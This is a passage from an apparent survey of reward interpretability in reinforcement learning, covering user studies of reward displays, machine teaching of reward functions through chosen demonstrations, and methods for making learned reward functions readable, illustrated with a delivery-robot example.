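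The smallest display produced the strongest statistical result, which fits the idea that too many bars overwhelm people. But participants who saw it were also asked the most direct question, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require keeping the agent and the question the same and varying only the number of bars. Crowding will get worse with more realistic agents, because the number of bars is the number of actions multiplied by the number of components. Ten of each would need 100 bars, unless the display drops some actions or shows only the differences that decide between two actions.

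It also matters when people see the bars. The tank players had to make each prediction before seeing the bars for that decision, so they had to apply what they had learned on one map to another. People comparing priorities were asked about the same agent whose bars they had been studying. The tank players' task is closer to what the delivery robot's owners need to do, because they will meet the robot in corridors without a chart to look at.

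*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes a newer study design that tries to make questions about goals harder to answer from the chart alone. A separate agent is trained on each of several reward functions in the same environment. People then see a situation with an explanation of what one agent does there, and pick that agent's goal from a list of the agents' goals. The design could be adapted to test whether people can spot a wrong objective, by listing both the goal the designers intended and the one they rewarded by mistake. However, the list itself would be a hint that the agent might have a different goal. Eight of the tank players found the fault without such a hint.

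People can compare priorities without judging whether those priorities are good. One of the highway agents, called Dazed and Confused, earned 8 points for changing lanes, 5 for keeping right and 1 for speeding up. Participants got full marks for recognizing that it prioritized changing lanes, and they were not asked whether a car should. The display also had bars for only the three positive rewards, so even a participant who read every chart correctly would not have learned the penalty for a crash, which a passenger would most want to check. All the highway agents lost 3 points for a crash, fewer than most of them earned for their most rewarded manoeuvre. They still had a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ended the run and they lost all later rewards.

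## Teaching an objective through chosen demonstrations

In the highway experiments, people who saw only videos of an agent often ranked its priorities wrongly, even when the videos showed the moments that mattered most to its reward. Those aren't necessarily the moments from which a viewer learns most. Machine teaching starts with an assumption about how the viewer learns, then looks for the examples that would best teach that viewer a known target. Here the target is the agent's reward function, and the examples are demonstrations of its behavior. The usual assumption is that viewers infer the reward function through inverse reinforcement learning, which programs use to infer what people want.

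Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a printed list of weights is hard to turn into a plan and may include features that are hard to define, such as a driver's aggressiveness. They also cite an experiment by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan suggesting that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

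### From a route to a limit on the weights

In Lee and colleagues' main example, a robot with a package loses 1 point for every step and more for entering mud. Suppose a watcher knows the penalty for a step but not the extra penalty for mud. The robot takes two extra steps to avoid one patch of mud, so the mud penalty must be at least 2 points. It goes straight through another patch that would take four extra steps to avoid, so the penalty is at most 4 points.

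Someone who has seen both routes still can't tell what the robot would do if the way round took three extra steps. It would cross if mud cost 2.5 points and go round if mud cost 3.5, and both values fit everything so far. (The true cost in the example is 3, so the two options would be exactly equal.)

The same comparison works for any number of features. Let μ be the list of a route's feature totals, so that the route's total reward is w·μ. If the robot takes route A when it could have taken route B, then

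w·(μ_A − μ_B) ≥ 0

In the first demonstration, the robot's route crosses one fewer patch of mud than the alternative but takes two more steps, so −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0. With w_step at −1, this gives w_mud ≤ −2, the same limit as before.

Each such inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the behavioural equivalence class of the demonstrations, the set of reward functions under which everything the robot did was optimal. A whole policy also has an equivalence class, the set of reward functions under which it is optimal in every situation. An ideal learner who has narrowed the possibilities to that class can predict everything the robot will do in those situations. More demonstrations from the same situations would not help, because the remaining reward functions all make the same behaviour optimal there.

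### Finding the fewest demonstrations

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced a method for choosing the demonstrations that most narrow the range of possible reward weightings. The method draws many weightings at random and counts how many fit the demonstrations chosen so far, to estimate how much the learner still doesn't know. It then adds the demonstration that would rule out the most remaining weightings, and repeats until few enough are left.

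The method picks demonstrations that start where two options are almost equally good. In one task, the learner had to learn that dark ground is penalised more than light ground. The method started the demonstration where a long route over light ground was only slightly better than a short one over dark ground. From most other starting points, many different weightings would have led to the same choice, so a demonstration would have ruled out few of them. In Cakmak and Lopes's experiments, simulated learners that watched equally good behaviour from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well in the two tasks with different kinds of ground, and about 8 times as many in two tasks with a choice of goals.

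Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in this method. First, the number of remaining weightings is a poor guide to behaviour, because even a small set may contain some that lead to bad decisions. Second, an exact tie can end the lesson too early. Suppose the robot demonstrates both crossing the mud and taking a three-step detour. The penalty for mud must then exactly equal the penalty for three steps, which reduces the possible weights to a flat slice of the space. This slice has no volume, so none of the random weightings falls in it and the teaching stops, even though the robot may not yet have shown anything about another feature, such as how much it values recharging its battery.

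Brown and Niekum's own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), directly targets the policy's equivalence class. It works out the limits that define the class and discards redundant ones. For example, "the mud penalty is at least 1" adds nothing to "the mud penalty is at least 2". SCOT then lists which of the remaining limits each possible demonstration establishes, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most uncovered limits. Suppose recharging is worth 3.5 points to the robot and there are four possible demonstrations.

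| Route | What the robot does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Goes two steps out of its way to avoid mud | Mud costs at least 2 |
| B | Crosses mud to save four steps | Mud costs at most 4 |
| C | Avoids mud as in A, then goes two steps out of its way to recharge | Mud costs at least 2, recharging is worth at least 2 |
| D | Crosses mud as in B, then passes up a charger four steps out of its way | Mud costs at most 4, recharging is worth at most 4 |

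SCOT picks C and D, which cover all four limits between them, and leaves out A and B.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids with eight features. A simulated learner taught by the most thorough version of the older method chose wrongly in 19% of squares, and each lesson took almost three hours to prepare. SCOT prepared each lesson in about a second, and the learner chose wrongly in only 0.7% of squares. SCOT also showed about twice as many moves, 17 on average instead of 8, so the older method's shorter lessons were incomplete.

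### Watchers who aren't exact

Huang and colleagues start from the fact that people, unlike an ideal learner, can't spot that a drive is very slightly worse than optimal under a reward function and rule that function out. In their driving simulation, the exact method, which assumes an ideal learner, chose only one video to explain the car's whole reward function, because in that situation every other candidate reward would have produced a drive that was at least slightly different.

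They modelled the watcher as someone who begins with many possible weightings θ and updates their probabilities after each drive ξ:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

Kinds of watcher differ in P(ξ | θ), how plausible the drive seems to them if the car's weights are θ. For an exact watcher, it is 1 if the drive is optimal under θ and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues' inexact watchers tolerate some distance d between the drive they saw and the best drive under θ. With a deterministic effect, the watcher rules out θ if d exceeds a threshold and otherwise keeps it without penalty. With a probabilistic effect, P(ξ | θ) is proportional to e^(−λd), so θ becomes less likely as d grows but is never ruled out. If λ is 1, a weighting whose best drive is 2 units away from the observed one is about a seventh as plausible as a weighting that predicts the drive exactly.

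The researchers combined these two effects with three ways of measuring distance.

| Distance | What the watcher can't distinguish |
|---|---|
| Reward | Drives that earn nearly the same total under θ |
| Euclidean | Drives that stay close together on the road |
| Strategy | Drives of the same general type, such as merging in front of another car |

Two drives either share a strategy or don't, so the deterministic and probabilistic versions are identical, which leaves five different models instead of six.

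The simulation had 21,216 highway situations, each with one other car. The self-driving car's reward depended on its distance from the other car, acceleration, changes of speed, turning, and progress towards its goal. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Mechanical Turk, reported no requirement about AI training, and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples chosen for one model of the watcher. They then saw six new situations, picked which of four drives best matched the car's style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score was their confidence rating, made negative if they were wrong.

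The model with Euclidean distance and a deterministic effect produced the best results. Most of the other inexact models did little better than the exact one. Huang and colleagues then compared their best model with a car that doesn't choose its examples. Another group, of whom 28 passed the check, watched eight drives from random situations.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Best inexact model against exact model | Better (p = 0.025) |
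| Best inexact model against random drives | Not significantly better (p = 0.23) |
| Best inexact model, plus an example of every strategy, against random drives | Better (p = 0.049) |
| Random drives covering every strategy against ordinary random drives | Not significantly better (p = 0.159) |

The two significant results are weaker than they look, because the researchers picked the best of five models after seeing how people scored and did not correct either p-value for the number of comparisons they made. The drives chosen using the exact model, though optimal in theory, seemed to teach people less well than random drives.

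The third and fourth rows of the table come from a follow-up experiment, which Huang and colleagues ran after noticing a pattern in people's mistakes. Highway situations came in pairs of opposite strategies, such as merging in front of another car or merging behind it. People did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car merge only in front of others expected it to do so every time. The researchers counted examples of the tested strategy as helpful and, where there were none, examples of the opposite strategy as harmful. This count correlated strongly with scores (r = 0.83), but the total number of examples didn't (r = 0.03). They devised the count after seeing the data, which probably inflates the first correlation, but the difference between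 the two is large.

An ideal learner would never make this mistake, because an accurate demonstration can only remove wrong reward functions from the set. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly copy behaviour instead of inferring a reward, or may decide which strategy the car will use before thinking about details. Demonstrations of the delivery robot should show it crossing the hall as well as avoiding it. Owners who have only seen it take the corridor may not realize that it would cross the hall if the corridor were longer.

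### How people show a task

People who teach each other don't limit themselves to efficient behaviour. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared how people perform a task with how they demonstrate it. Their model of a teacher resembles someone explaining even numbers. The examples 2, 2 and 2 are all correct, but 2, 18 and 202 are better because they rule out other ideas. In the same way, the model teacher prefers the route from which an observer would most confidently infer the right reward:

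P(show route j | reward R) ∝ P(observer infers R | route j)^α

The higher α is, the more strictly the teacher sticks to the most informative routes.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half earned one based on how well a partner who watched them would later do. The second group took the less ambiguous route more often, in an average of 1.82 out of 3 rounds compared with 1.05, even though reaching the goal was enough to show which one it was.

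The second experiment had 58 participants and used coloured tiles that were either safe or took away 2 points. People only performing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program inferred the rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from the efficient routes, even though it assumed that people were simply performing the task.

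A robot could adopt the same habit, but its audience might misread it. If a delivery robot drove back and forth over stone to show that stone is harmless, people might think it gets points for driving on stone. Ho and colleagues' program could not infer this, because they had restricted it to rewards of zero or less for everything except the goal. The teaching methods for robots avoid the problem by showing only optimal behaviour, so they can't use one of the ways people make a point clear.

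Knowing that someone chose the demonstrations also changes what a learner can conclude. Brown and Niekum built a learning program that checks whether a good teacher of a given reward would have picked these demonstrations, so it can learn from what the teacher left out. In a task of sorting balls into bins, it needed fewer demonstrations than a standard program. Huang and colleagues' participants may have reasoned similarly when they concluded that a car they had never seen merge behind another would never do so. If so, a badly chosen set of examples leads people to false conclusions as well as leaving gaps in their knowledge.

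### Adjusting the lesson to the learner

Lee, Admoni and Simmons spent several years adapting SCOT for people. In their experiments, a robot moved around small grids, and participants predicted its best route in new grids. The researchers told participants which features affected the reward but not their weights. They also replaced mud, packages and skateboards with coloured shapes so that nobody could guess a weight from the type of object. They recruited participants through Prolific and stated no requirement about AI training.

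*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) describes the first experiments, which involved 162 people. In one, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per task that set loose, moderate or the tightest possible limits on the weights. People who saw SCOT's demonstrations, which set the tightest limits, predicted 61% of routes correctly, compared with 65% for moderate limits and 67% for loose ones. These differences weren't significant. People also rated SCOT's demonstrations as the least informative, although in theory they were the most informative and should have led to the best predictions.

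The other 108 people saw five demonstrations per task, and the researchers varied their order and appearance. Teachers often use scaffolding, giving learners easier steps before harder ones. Here the easier demonstrations set looser limits. Overall, going from easy to hard worked no better than the reverse order or showing only hard demonstrations. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only hard demonstrations did best, getting 46% right, compared with 34% for those who went from easy to hard. Visual design helped more. People got 45% of the hardest tests right when consecutive scenes had little clutter and looked alike except for the detail that changed the robot's route, compared with 31% when the scenes were cluttered and dissimilar.

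In these experiments, the researchers also found a way to predict which tests people would find hard. A person needs only a rough idea of the reward to predict the right route when many weightings lead to it (a large equivalence class), but needs to know the weights well when few do. Across all 162 participants, 89% of answers were correct on tests with a large equivalence class, compared with 68% and 36% on tests with smaller ones. A study that uses only easy tests could therefore make almost any explanation look successful.

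In their next attempt, in 2022, Lee and colleagues changed which alternatives the program compares with the robot's route. SCOT uses routes that differ by a single move and then continue as the robot would. Some of these make no sense under any reward, such as a route that first avoids mud and then enters it. A person is more likely to compare the robot's route with what they expected it to do. Someone who has just seen the robot go two steps out of its way to avoid mud may expect it to go four steps out of its way too. If it then goes through the mud, they learn from the surprise that the penalty for mud is smaller than they thought.

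To find such surprises, the program samples weightings the learner might believe and computes the route each would predict. It then shows the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of those weightings, updates its estimate of what the learner believes, and repeats. The researchers also tried introducing the features gradually. The robot could first show how it weighs mud against steps, then recharging against steps, and finally all three.

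Lee and colleagues analyzed results from 212 of 216 participants after removing outliers. Demonstrations chosen for surprise made no significant difference overall, but they had opposite effects on easy and hard tests. On easy tests, people who saw them got 83% right, compared with 90% for those who saw demonstrations chosen by the earlier method. On hard tests, they got 44% right, compared with 37% (p = 0.048). They also reported more mental effort. Introducing features gradually had no significant effect, perhaps because each task had only three features.

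By the end, all the groups had seen demonstrations that in theory contained the same information, so an ideal learner would have scored equally well in each. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first surprises came too soon, before people had grasped the basics. After each demonstration, the program moved on as if people had absorbed it, without checking.

### Checking what people have learned

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added the missing check. Its program keeps an estimate of a person's beliefs in a particle filter, which is a large collection of guesses called particles. Each particle is one possible set of weights, paired with the probability that the person holds it.

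As before, each demonstration sets a limit on the weights. Guesses that satisfy the limit stay as likely as they were, and guesses that violate it become exponentially less likely the further they are from it. A wrong answer in a test also sets a limit, because the person has judged their own route to be at least as good as the correct one. Occasionally the program replaces unlikely guesses with new ones near the likely ones, and if the evidence conflicts too strongly, it starts again. This flexibility matters because people forget and misunderstand. If the program had permanently deleted the guess that crossing mud is less bad than taking two extra steps, it couldn't account for someone who then walked the robot through the mud to save two steps.

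The robot bases its lessons on this estimate. It gives demonstrations about one trade-off, such as mud against steps, and then tests the person on it. If they get it wrong, the robot shows the right route beside theirs, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and sets a new test. If they fail again, it keeps testing and correcting them until they succeed.

The researchers compared three versions of the lesson with 204 people, after two exclusions. The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests for each task. The researchers measured the regret of people's predicted routes, as in the best-demonstration measure, so lower figures are better.

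| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, with further demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full version reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle version didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so the experiment can't show how much the extra help after mistakes contributed. Judging by the averages, most of the improvement came with the tests and corrections.

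Nearly all of the clear benefit was in the harder of two tasks, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. In that task, the robot can pick up a skateboard, which reduces the penalty for each later step. Whether it should do so depends on how far away the skateboard is and how far the robot has to go afterwards. For example, if riding saves half a point per step and fetching the skateboard takes two extra steps at one point each, fetching it is better only when more than four steps remain. People have to combine several quantities to work this out, so knowing the weights alone isn't enough.

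Participants didn't notice the improvement. The three groups rated their understanding of the robot similarly. In the skateboard task, people who got tests and corrections but no further help found the lessons less usable than people who only watched demonstrations. Several of them asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

In the final tests, people drew more routes of the kind they had practised during the lessons, so better scores don't show that they could have stated the weights or noticed bad ones.

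### Learners who infer rewards and learners who copy

All these methods assume that people reason from behaviour to reward. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025, online August 2026), Narayan collected some of the most direct evidence on whether they do. Narayan mainly wanted to test a technique from mathematics teaching, in which pupils learn by finding the mistake in a wrong solution. Narayan took common wrong answers from Lee and colleagues' earlier data, such as a route through mud that the robot would have avoided, and asked one group to explain and correct the errors. A second group predicted the robot's route and explained their reasoning, and a control group only made predictions.

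Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned about a day later for a second test. Neither technique had a significant effect on either test. The groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the two tests while the control group got worse, which Narayan interprets as a sign of better retention. But the differences were well within what chance could produce (p = 0.59 for correct answers and p = 0.23 for regret). With 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could only have detected a very large effect, so it provides little evidence about whether erroneous examples work.

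The written explanations are more useful. Two coders sorted 363 of them by type of reasoning, agreeing on 78% of those they both read. Narayan then assigned each of the 25 people who had given explanations to the type they used most often.

| Most frequent type of explanation | People |
|---|---|
| Weighing the costs and benefits of features | 15 |
| Restating the task or its rules | 4 |
| Saying how confused or confident they felt | 3 |
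| Copying earlier demonstrations | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The 15 participants who weighed costs and benefits reasoned as the theory assumes, and they mostly did better on the tests than the others. One wrote that a detour to a charging station would add too much distance to be worth it. A participant who copied explained, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."

Narayan takes this as support for modelling people as inverse reinforcement learners. That is fair for most of these participants, but 10 of the 25 mostly explained themselves in other ways. The link with test scores may also run in the opposite direction, since people who understand the robot can describe its trade-offs, while others can only restate the rules or say they are confused.

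The instructions may have encouraged this reasoning too. In 2021, Lee and colleagues sorted their participants' comments, and two coders found 25 and 27 that resembled inverse reinforcement learning, but only 7 and 9 that resembled copying. The tutorial had told everyone that the robot's score depended on a weighted set of features, and Lee and colleagues point out that this may have prompted people to look for the weights. Someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor gets no such tutorial. Comments resembling inverse reinforcement learning were also more common among people who had seen five demonstrations than among those who had seen two or three, so people may fall back on copying when a task is unfamiliar.

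### What the watcher has to know already

The mathematics of choosing demonstrations depends on what the teacher and the learner know, and on how the agent behaves. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* notes that the standard methods require the teacher to know both the true reward and how the learner learns. A designer can usually supply the reward if someone wrote it by hand. The experiments with people show that it is much harder to specify how the learner learns.

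The methods also assume that the agent acts optimally. Suppose the robot with the package gets lost and takes six extra steps around a patch of mud. Someone who took every step as optimal would conclude that the penalty for mud is at least 6 points. The earlier demonstration showed that it is at most 4, so no weight would fit both. Someone who allowed for mistakes would settle on a value that fits most of what they saw, but it would be wrong by an unknown amount. The experimenters avoided this problem by using environments small enough to compute the best behaviour. For a large system, designers may have to film whatever the trained agent does, and films of the CoinRun agent would teach people the wrong reward.

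Another assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Mathematically, this doesn't limit which rewards can be expressed, but it can seriously limit which ones the watcher can infer. If the delivery robot loses points for noise only at night, the watcher must have "noise at night" in mind as a feature. Someone who thinks of noise and darkness as two separate penalties won't find any pair of weights that fits the robot's behaviour.

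This is a special case of the most important assumption, that people already know the relevant features. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and leave agreeing on features to future work. Lee and colleagues told their participants what the features were. Neither group tested whether people can discover a feature from demonstrations.

The faulty hall reward shows what can go wrong. The robot loses 3 points for each step in the entrance hall, but its owners believe its reward depends only on time, battery and wood. In the old building, they see it take the slow corridor, where it loses 18 points, instead of the hall route, where it would lose 9 points for time and battery and take 4 steps on wood. They correctly calculate that the robot must lose at least 2.25 points for each of those steps, but they attribute the penalty to wood. Further demonstrations there can only bring their estimate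 closer to 3, and the better the demonstrations are, the more confident the owners become in the wrong explanation.

A demonstration from the new building would weaken that confidence. There the robot takes ten steps through the library, five on parquet, although the route through the stone hall takes only eight and has no wood. To explain this with time, battery and wood, the owners would have to conclude that the robot gains at least 0.6 points for every step on wood. That contradicts what they learned in the old building, so no weights on their three features fit both demonstrations. An attentive owner might realize that something else must matter. Others might blame a malfunction, and a particle filter that restarted after the contradiction would start with the same three features. Demonstrations still have an advantage over a list of weights, because an owner who cares about the parquet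 needs no calculation to object when the robot drives over it.

But the teaching methods wouldn't necessarily choose the library demonstration, because they select routes that narrow down the weights of the features in the reward, and wood isn't one of those features. Designers could fix this by adding wood to the list with a weight of zero. The program would then have to teach people that wood doesn't affect the reward, using a route where wood and the hall don't occur together. Designers would have to suspect that people will think of wood, and they would need access to a building, real or simulated, where the hall floor is made of something else. Designers who believe that their penalty protects the floor are unlikely to suspect this or look for such a building. People who notice the fault could respond with their own demonstrations, which the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026)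 requests after explaining which features it needs to learn about.

A consideration missing from the reward is even less likely to appear in a lesson. If the robot's reward doesn't depend on where it parks, a demonstration of it blocking a fire door sets no limit on any weight, and SCOT would leave the demonstration out as uninformative. The visual design that helped Lee and colleagues' participants with hard tests could make this worse, because it removes objects that don't affect the robot's route. Those would include fire doors if the reward has no penalty for blocking them.

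## Making an opaque learned reward readable

Lists of weights, reward bars and chosen demonstrations all depend on named features or components, which a learned reward function may not have. If the delivery robot's owners trained a neural network on their comparisons between routes, the network would take in a floor plan or camera image and return a number, with nothing inside it labelled "wood" or "battery".

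Training the robot on this network is an expensive way to test the reward, and if the robot then behaves badly, the owners can't tell whether the reward is wrong or the robot has failed to learn from it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue for examining the reward directly. They expect agents' behaviour to become harder to follow as agents grow more capable, while the objectives stay about as simple as they are now. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through a strange city can't predict the turns but knows the destination.

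### What general tools found

Michaud and colleagues applied standard tools for interpreting neural networks to learned rewards. They used saliency maps to guess how a reward worked, then tested the guess with handmade inputs. Their networks learned from the true reward for each move, which is much better information than human feedback usually provides.

In one task, an agent on a small grid gets 1 point for reaching a goal square, which is either at the top left or at the bottom right. The learned reward closely matched the true one on ordinary runs, but the saliency maps showed that its output depended almost entirely on the picture after each move. A successful agent covers the goal in that picture, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network returned 1 whenever no goal was visible. When they erased the goal, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal.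 With a second goal on the grid, the output was close to 0 when the agent reached one of them, and with many goals it was far below 0.

In the researchers' tests, agents trained on this wrong rule did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even on a grid with two goals. But the rule would fail badly on a grid with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

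In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended most on the score display. The digits change at the moment the player earns points, so a network can predict the reward without learning anything else about the game. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the network relied on the ball. When the researchers hid the Seaquest score, the network's output became noisy, but an agent trained on that output still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward.

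Saliency maps can't predict this kind of result because they treat every change in the output as equally important. Doubling all the rewards changes every number but doesn't affect the agent's decisions. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best squares can send the agent somewhere else, even though the numbers may hardly change.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

Potential shaping also leaves decisions unchanged, but it is much harder to spot than doubling. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

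r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each move adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, nearly all of these terms cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁), and the second move, which counts γ times as much, subtracts γΦ(s₁). Only −Φ(s₀) remains, as long as the final state has a potential of zero. The agent can't choose where it starts, so every route's total changes by the same amount and the best route stays the best. This holds for any environment dynamics (the rules for what happens after each action).

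Suppose the delivery robot starts at the top left of a two-by-two grid and has to reach its dock at the bottom right. The top right square is wood and the bottom left is stone. The owners want to give 10 points for docking and take off 3 for entering the wood square, with γ at 0.9. Their network has learned a shaped version of this reward, with potentials of 10 for the start, 20 for wood, −10 for stone and 0 for the dock.

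| Move | Learned reward | Owners' reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to wood | +5 | −3 |
| Start to stone | −19 | 0 |
| Wood to start | −11 | 0 |
| Stone to start | +19 | 0 |
| Wood to dock | −10 | +10 |
| Stone to dock | +20 | +10 |
| Discounted total, over wood | −4 | 6 |
| Discounted total, over stone | −1 | 9 |

The stone route is better by exactly 3 points in both columns, even though the learned rewards seem to give the robot points for driving on wood and take points away for driving on stone. Going back and forth between the start and the stone square looks worthwhile at +19 per round trip, but it totals −10 if the robot does it forever.

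### Simplifying the reward before showing it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the potentials that make a learned reward easiest to read, then display the result. Their method needs only the reward's outputs, so it works on any kind of network. They try two measures of simplicity and minimize each in turn:

J_sparse = average of f(rₜ)

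J_smooth = average of f(rₜ − rₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). The sparse version pushes most rewards towards zero so that the reader can concentrate on the exceptions. The smooth version minimizes changes in reward between consecutive steps so that the reader can follow a trend. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several versions, because neither measure covers everything that makes a reward easy to understand.

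The simplest version may not be the one the owners had in mind, and it can change what people think the robot is for even when it doesn't change the robot's behaviour. On the four squares, the combined size of the rewards is 84 for the learned version and 23 for the owners' version. The sparse search with f(x) = |x| reduces it to 6.8. Its map takes off 3 points for entering wood and 1.9 for each move back to the start, and gives 0 for everything else, including docking. The stone route is still better by 3 points, but the map shows a robot that avoids mistakes, while the owners would describe one that earns points for docking.

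Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid with 1 point for a single goal. They disguised this reward with three sets of potentials, one of them random, and both measures recovered something close to the original each time. On a grid that size, small penalties for every wrong move probably add up to more than the few reward values at the goal. The method also worked on a reward for following a diagonal path.

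Rewards learned from data were harder to make readable. For rewards learned on these grids from simulated comparisons, preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see, but the maps remained noisy and hard to understand. Rewards inferred from demonstrations were even further from the true reward, and preprocessing didn't make them understandable. Preprocessing worked better on mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to get up a hill. It made plots of the reward over time during expert runs clearly simpler, though not clean.

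Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward. That seems right, because the same method recovered the true mountain-car reward exactly from two of its three disguised versions. A noisy map therefore suggests that something is wrong with the learned reward, though it doesn't show what. Jenner and Gleave did not test the maps on readers, so the only evidence that the method makes rewards readable is how the maps look.

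### What a simpler map can hide

Potential shaping is safe even if the environment changes, but some other simplifications aren't. Jenner and Gleave mention one that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the robot can take a short cut on which, one time in ten, it skids on to the wood and loses 30 points, an average loss of 3 points per trip. A simpler reward would take off 3 points for every trip and nothing for skidding, and the best route would be the same. If the cleaners then polish the floor and the robot skids half the time, the average loss rises to 15 points under the original reward but stays at 3 under the simpler one. The simpler reward would wrongly make the short cut look as good as before, and the map would not show that skidding mattered.

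Potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can make the best policy easier or harder to find, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified reward. In Lunar Lander, reward bars showed that shaping rewards governed nearly every decision. If those rewards follow the potential formula, preprocessing could remove them from view and hide the agent's dependence on them.

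A map also shows only the situations somebody chose to draw. A map of the old office building would look the same for the wood reward and the hall reward, however well the program simplified it. The mountain-car plots cover only runs by an expert, so they don't show the reward in places an expert would never take the car.

### Comparing two paths

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) leaves the reward as it is and shows examples of how it scores behaviour. A counterfactual trajectory explanation consists of a short piece of the agent's path, an altered path from the same starting point, and the average reward of each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets +4 and a car that swerves gets +2, so a viewer might guess that the reward penalizes swerving or getting close to the other lane. COViz,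 which shows the outcome of an agent's second-best action, uses similar pairs to explain the agent's choices rather than the reward.

There are far too many possible pairs to show, so a program picks them by six criteria.

| Criterion | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two rewards |
| Proximity | Paths that stay similar |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown |
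| State importance | Starting points where the agent strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | Altered paths with a high reward, which a trained agent might plausibly take |
| Sparsity | Short paths |

The program scales each criterion to between 0 and 1 and adds them up with weights. To find a good pair, it tries every point on the original path as a starting point and builds an altered path one action at a time. Before each action, it runs ten trials. Each trial extends a promising partial path, completes it at random, scores the resulting pair and uses the score to update the estimates of the actions that led there. The program then takes the action with the best estimate. This method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves. A quicker alternative departs from the original path three times and then lets the trained agent continue.

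Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. They used a neural network in place of a human viewer, trained it on 800 pairs, and then had it predict the rewards of new paths and the differences between them.

The tree search produced the most informative pairs and random choice the least. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the quicker method. Even with the best pairs, the correlation between the network's predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few examples and a noisy reward that often gave different values to situations that looked alike. Giving more weight to validity helped the network most, while giving more weight to sparsity made little difference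 or hurt.

The experiment shows that these pairs are informative to a proxy network, but not that they are informative to people. The network received 46 hand-designed measurements, such as the time spent using an item, and could compare all of them across hundreds of pairs. A person would see only a few pairs and have to work out which differences matter. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that people can consider only a few differences at once, so short paths may matter far more to people than to a network. The researchers also tested only one reward in one environment.

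Another limitation is that every altered path is one the agent could really take, which they present as an advantage because viewers never see impossible situations. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the fault in their grid reward with an impossible situation, a picture with the goal erased. That reward gave nearly correct numbers on paths the agent could take, so pairs of such paths would have made it look sound.

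Pairs of paths are also useful when people already know the reward. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the reward as given and looks for better actions, so if the reward were wrong, the "better" actions would be wrong too. In its example, a small change to an hour of insulin doses raises the total reward for good blood sugar control from 12.8 to 13.7.

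### Learning the reward as a tree

Researchers can learn the reward in a readable form from the start, so that they don't have to explain a neural network. One such form is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the robot is on wood and whether it is within two metres of its dock. Each combination of answers leads to a leaf, which holds a reward. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) showed how to learn such trees from people's choices between pairs of paths. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) improved the method.

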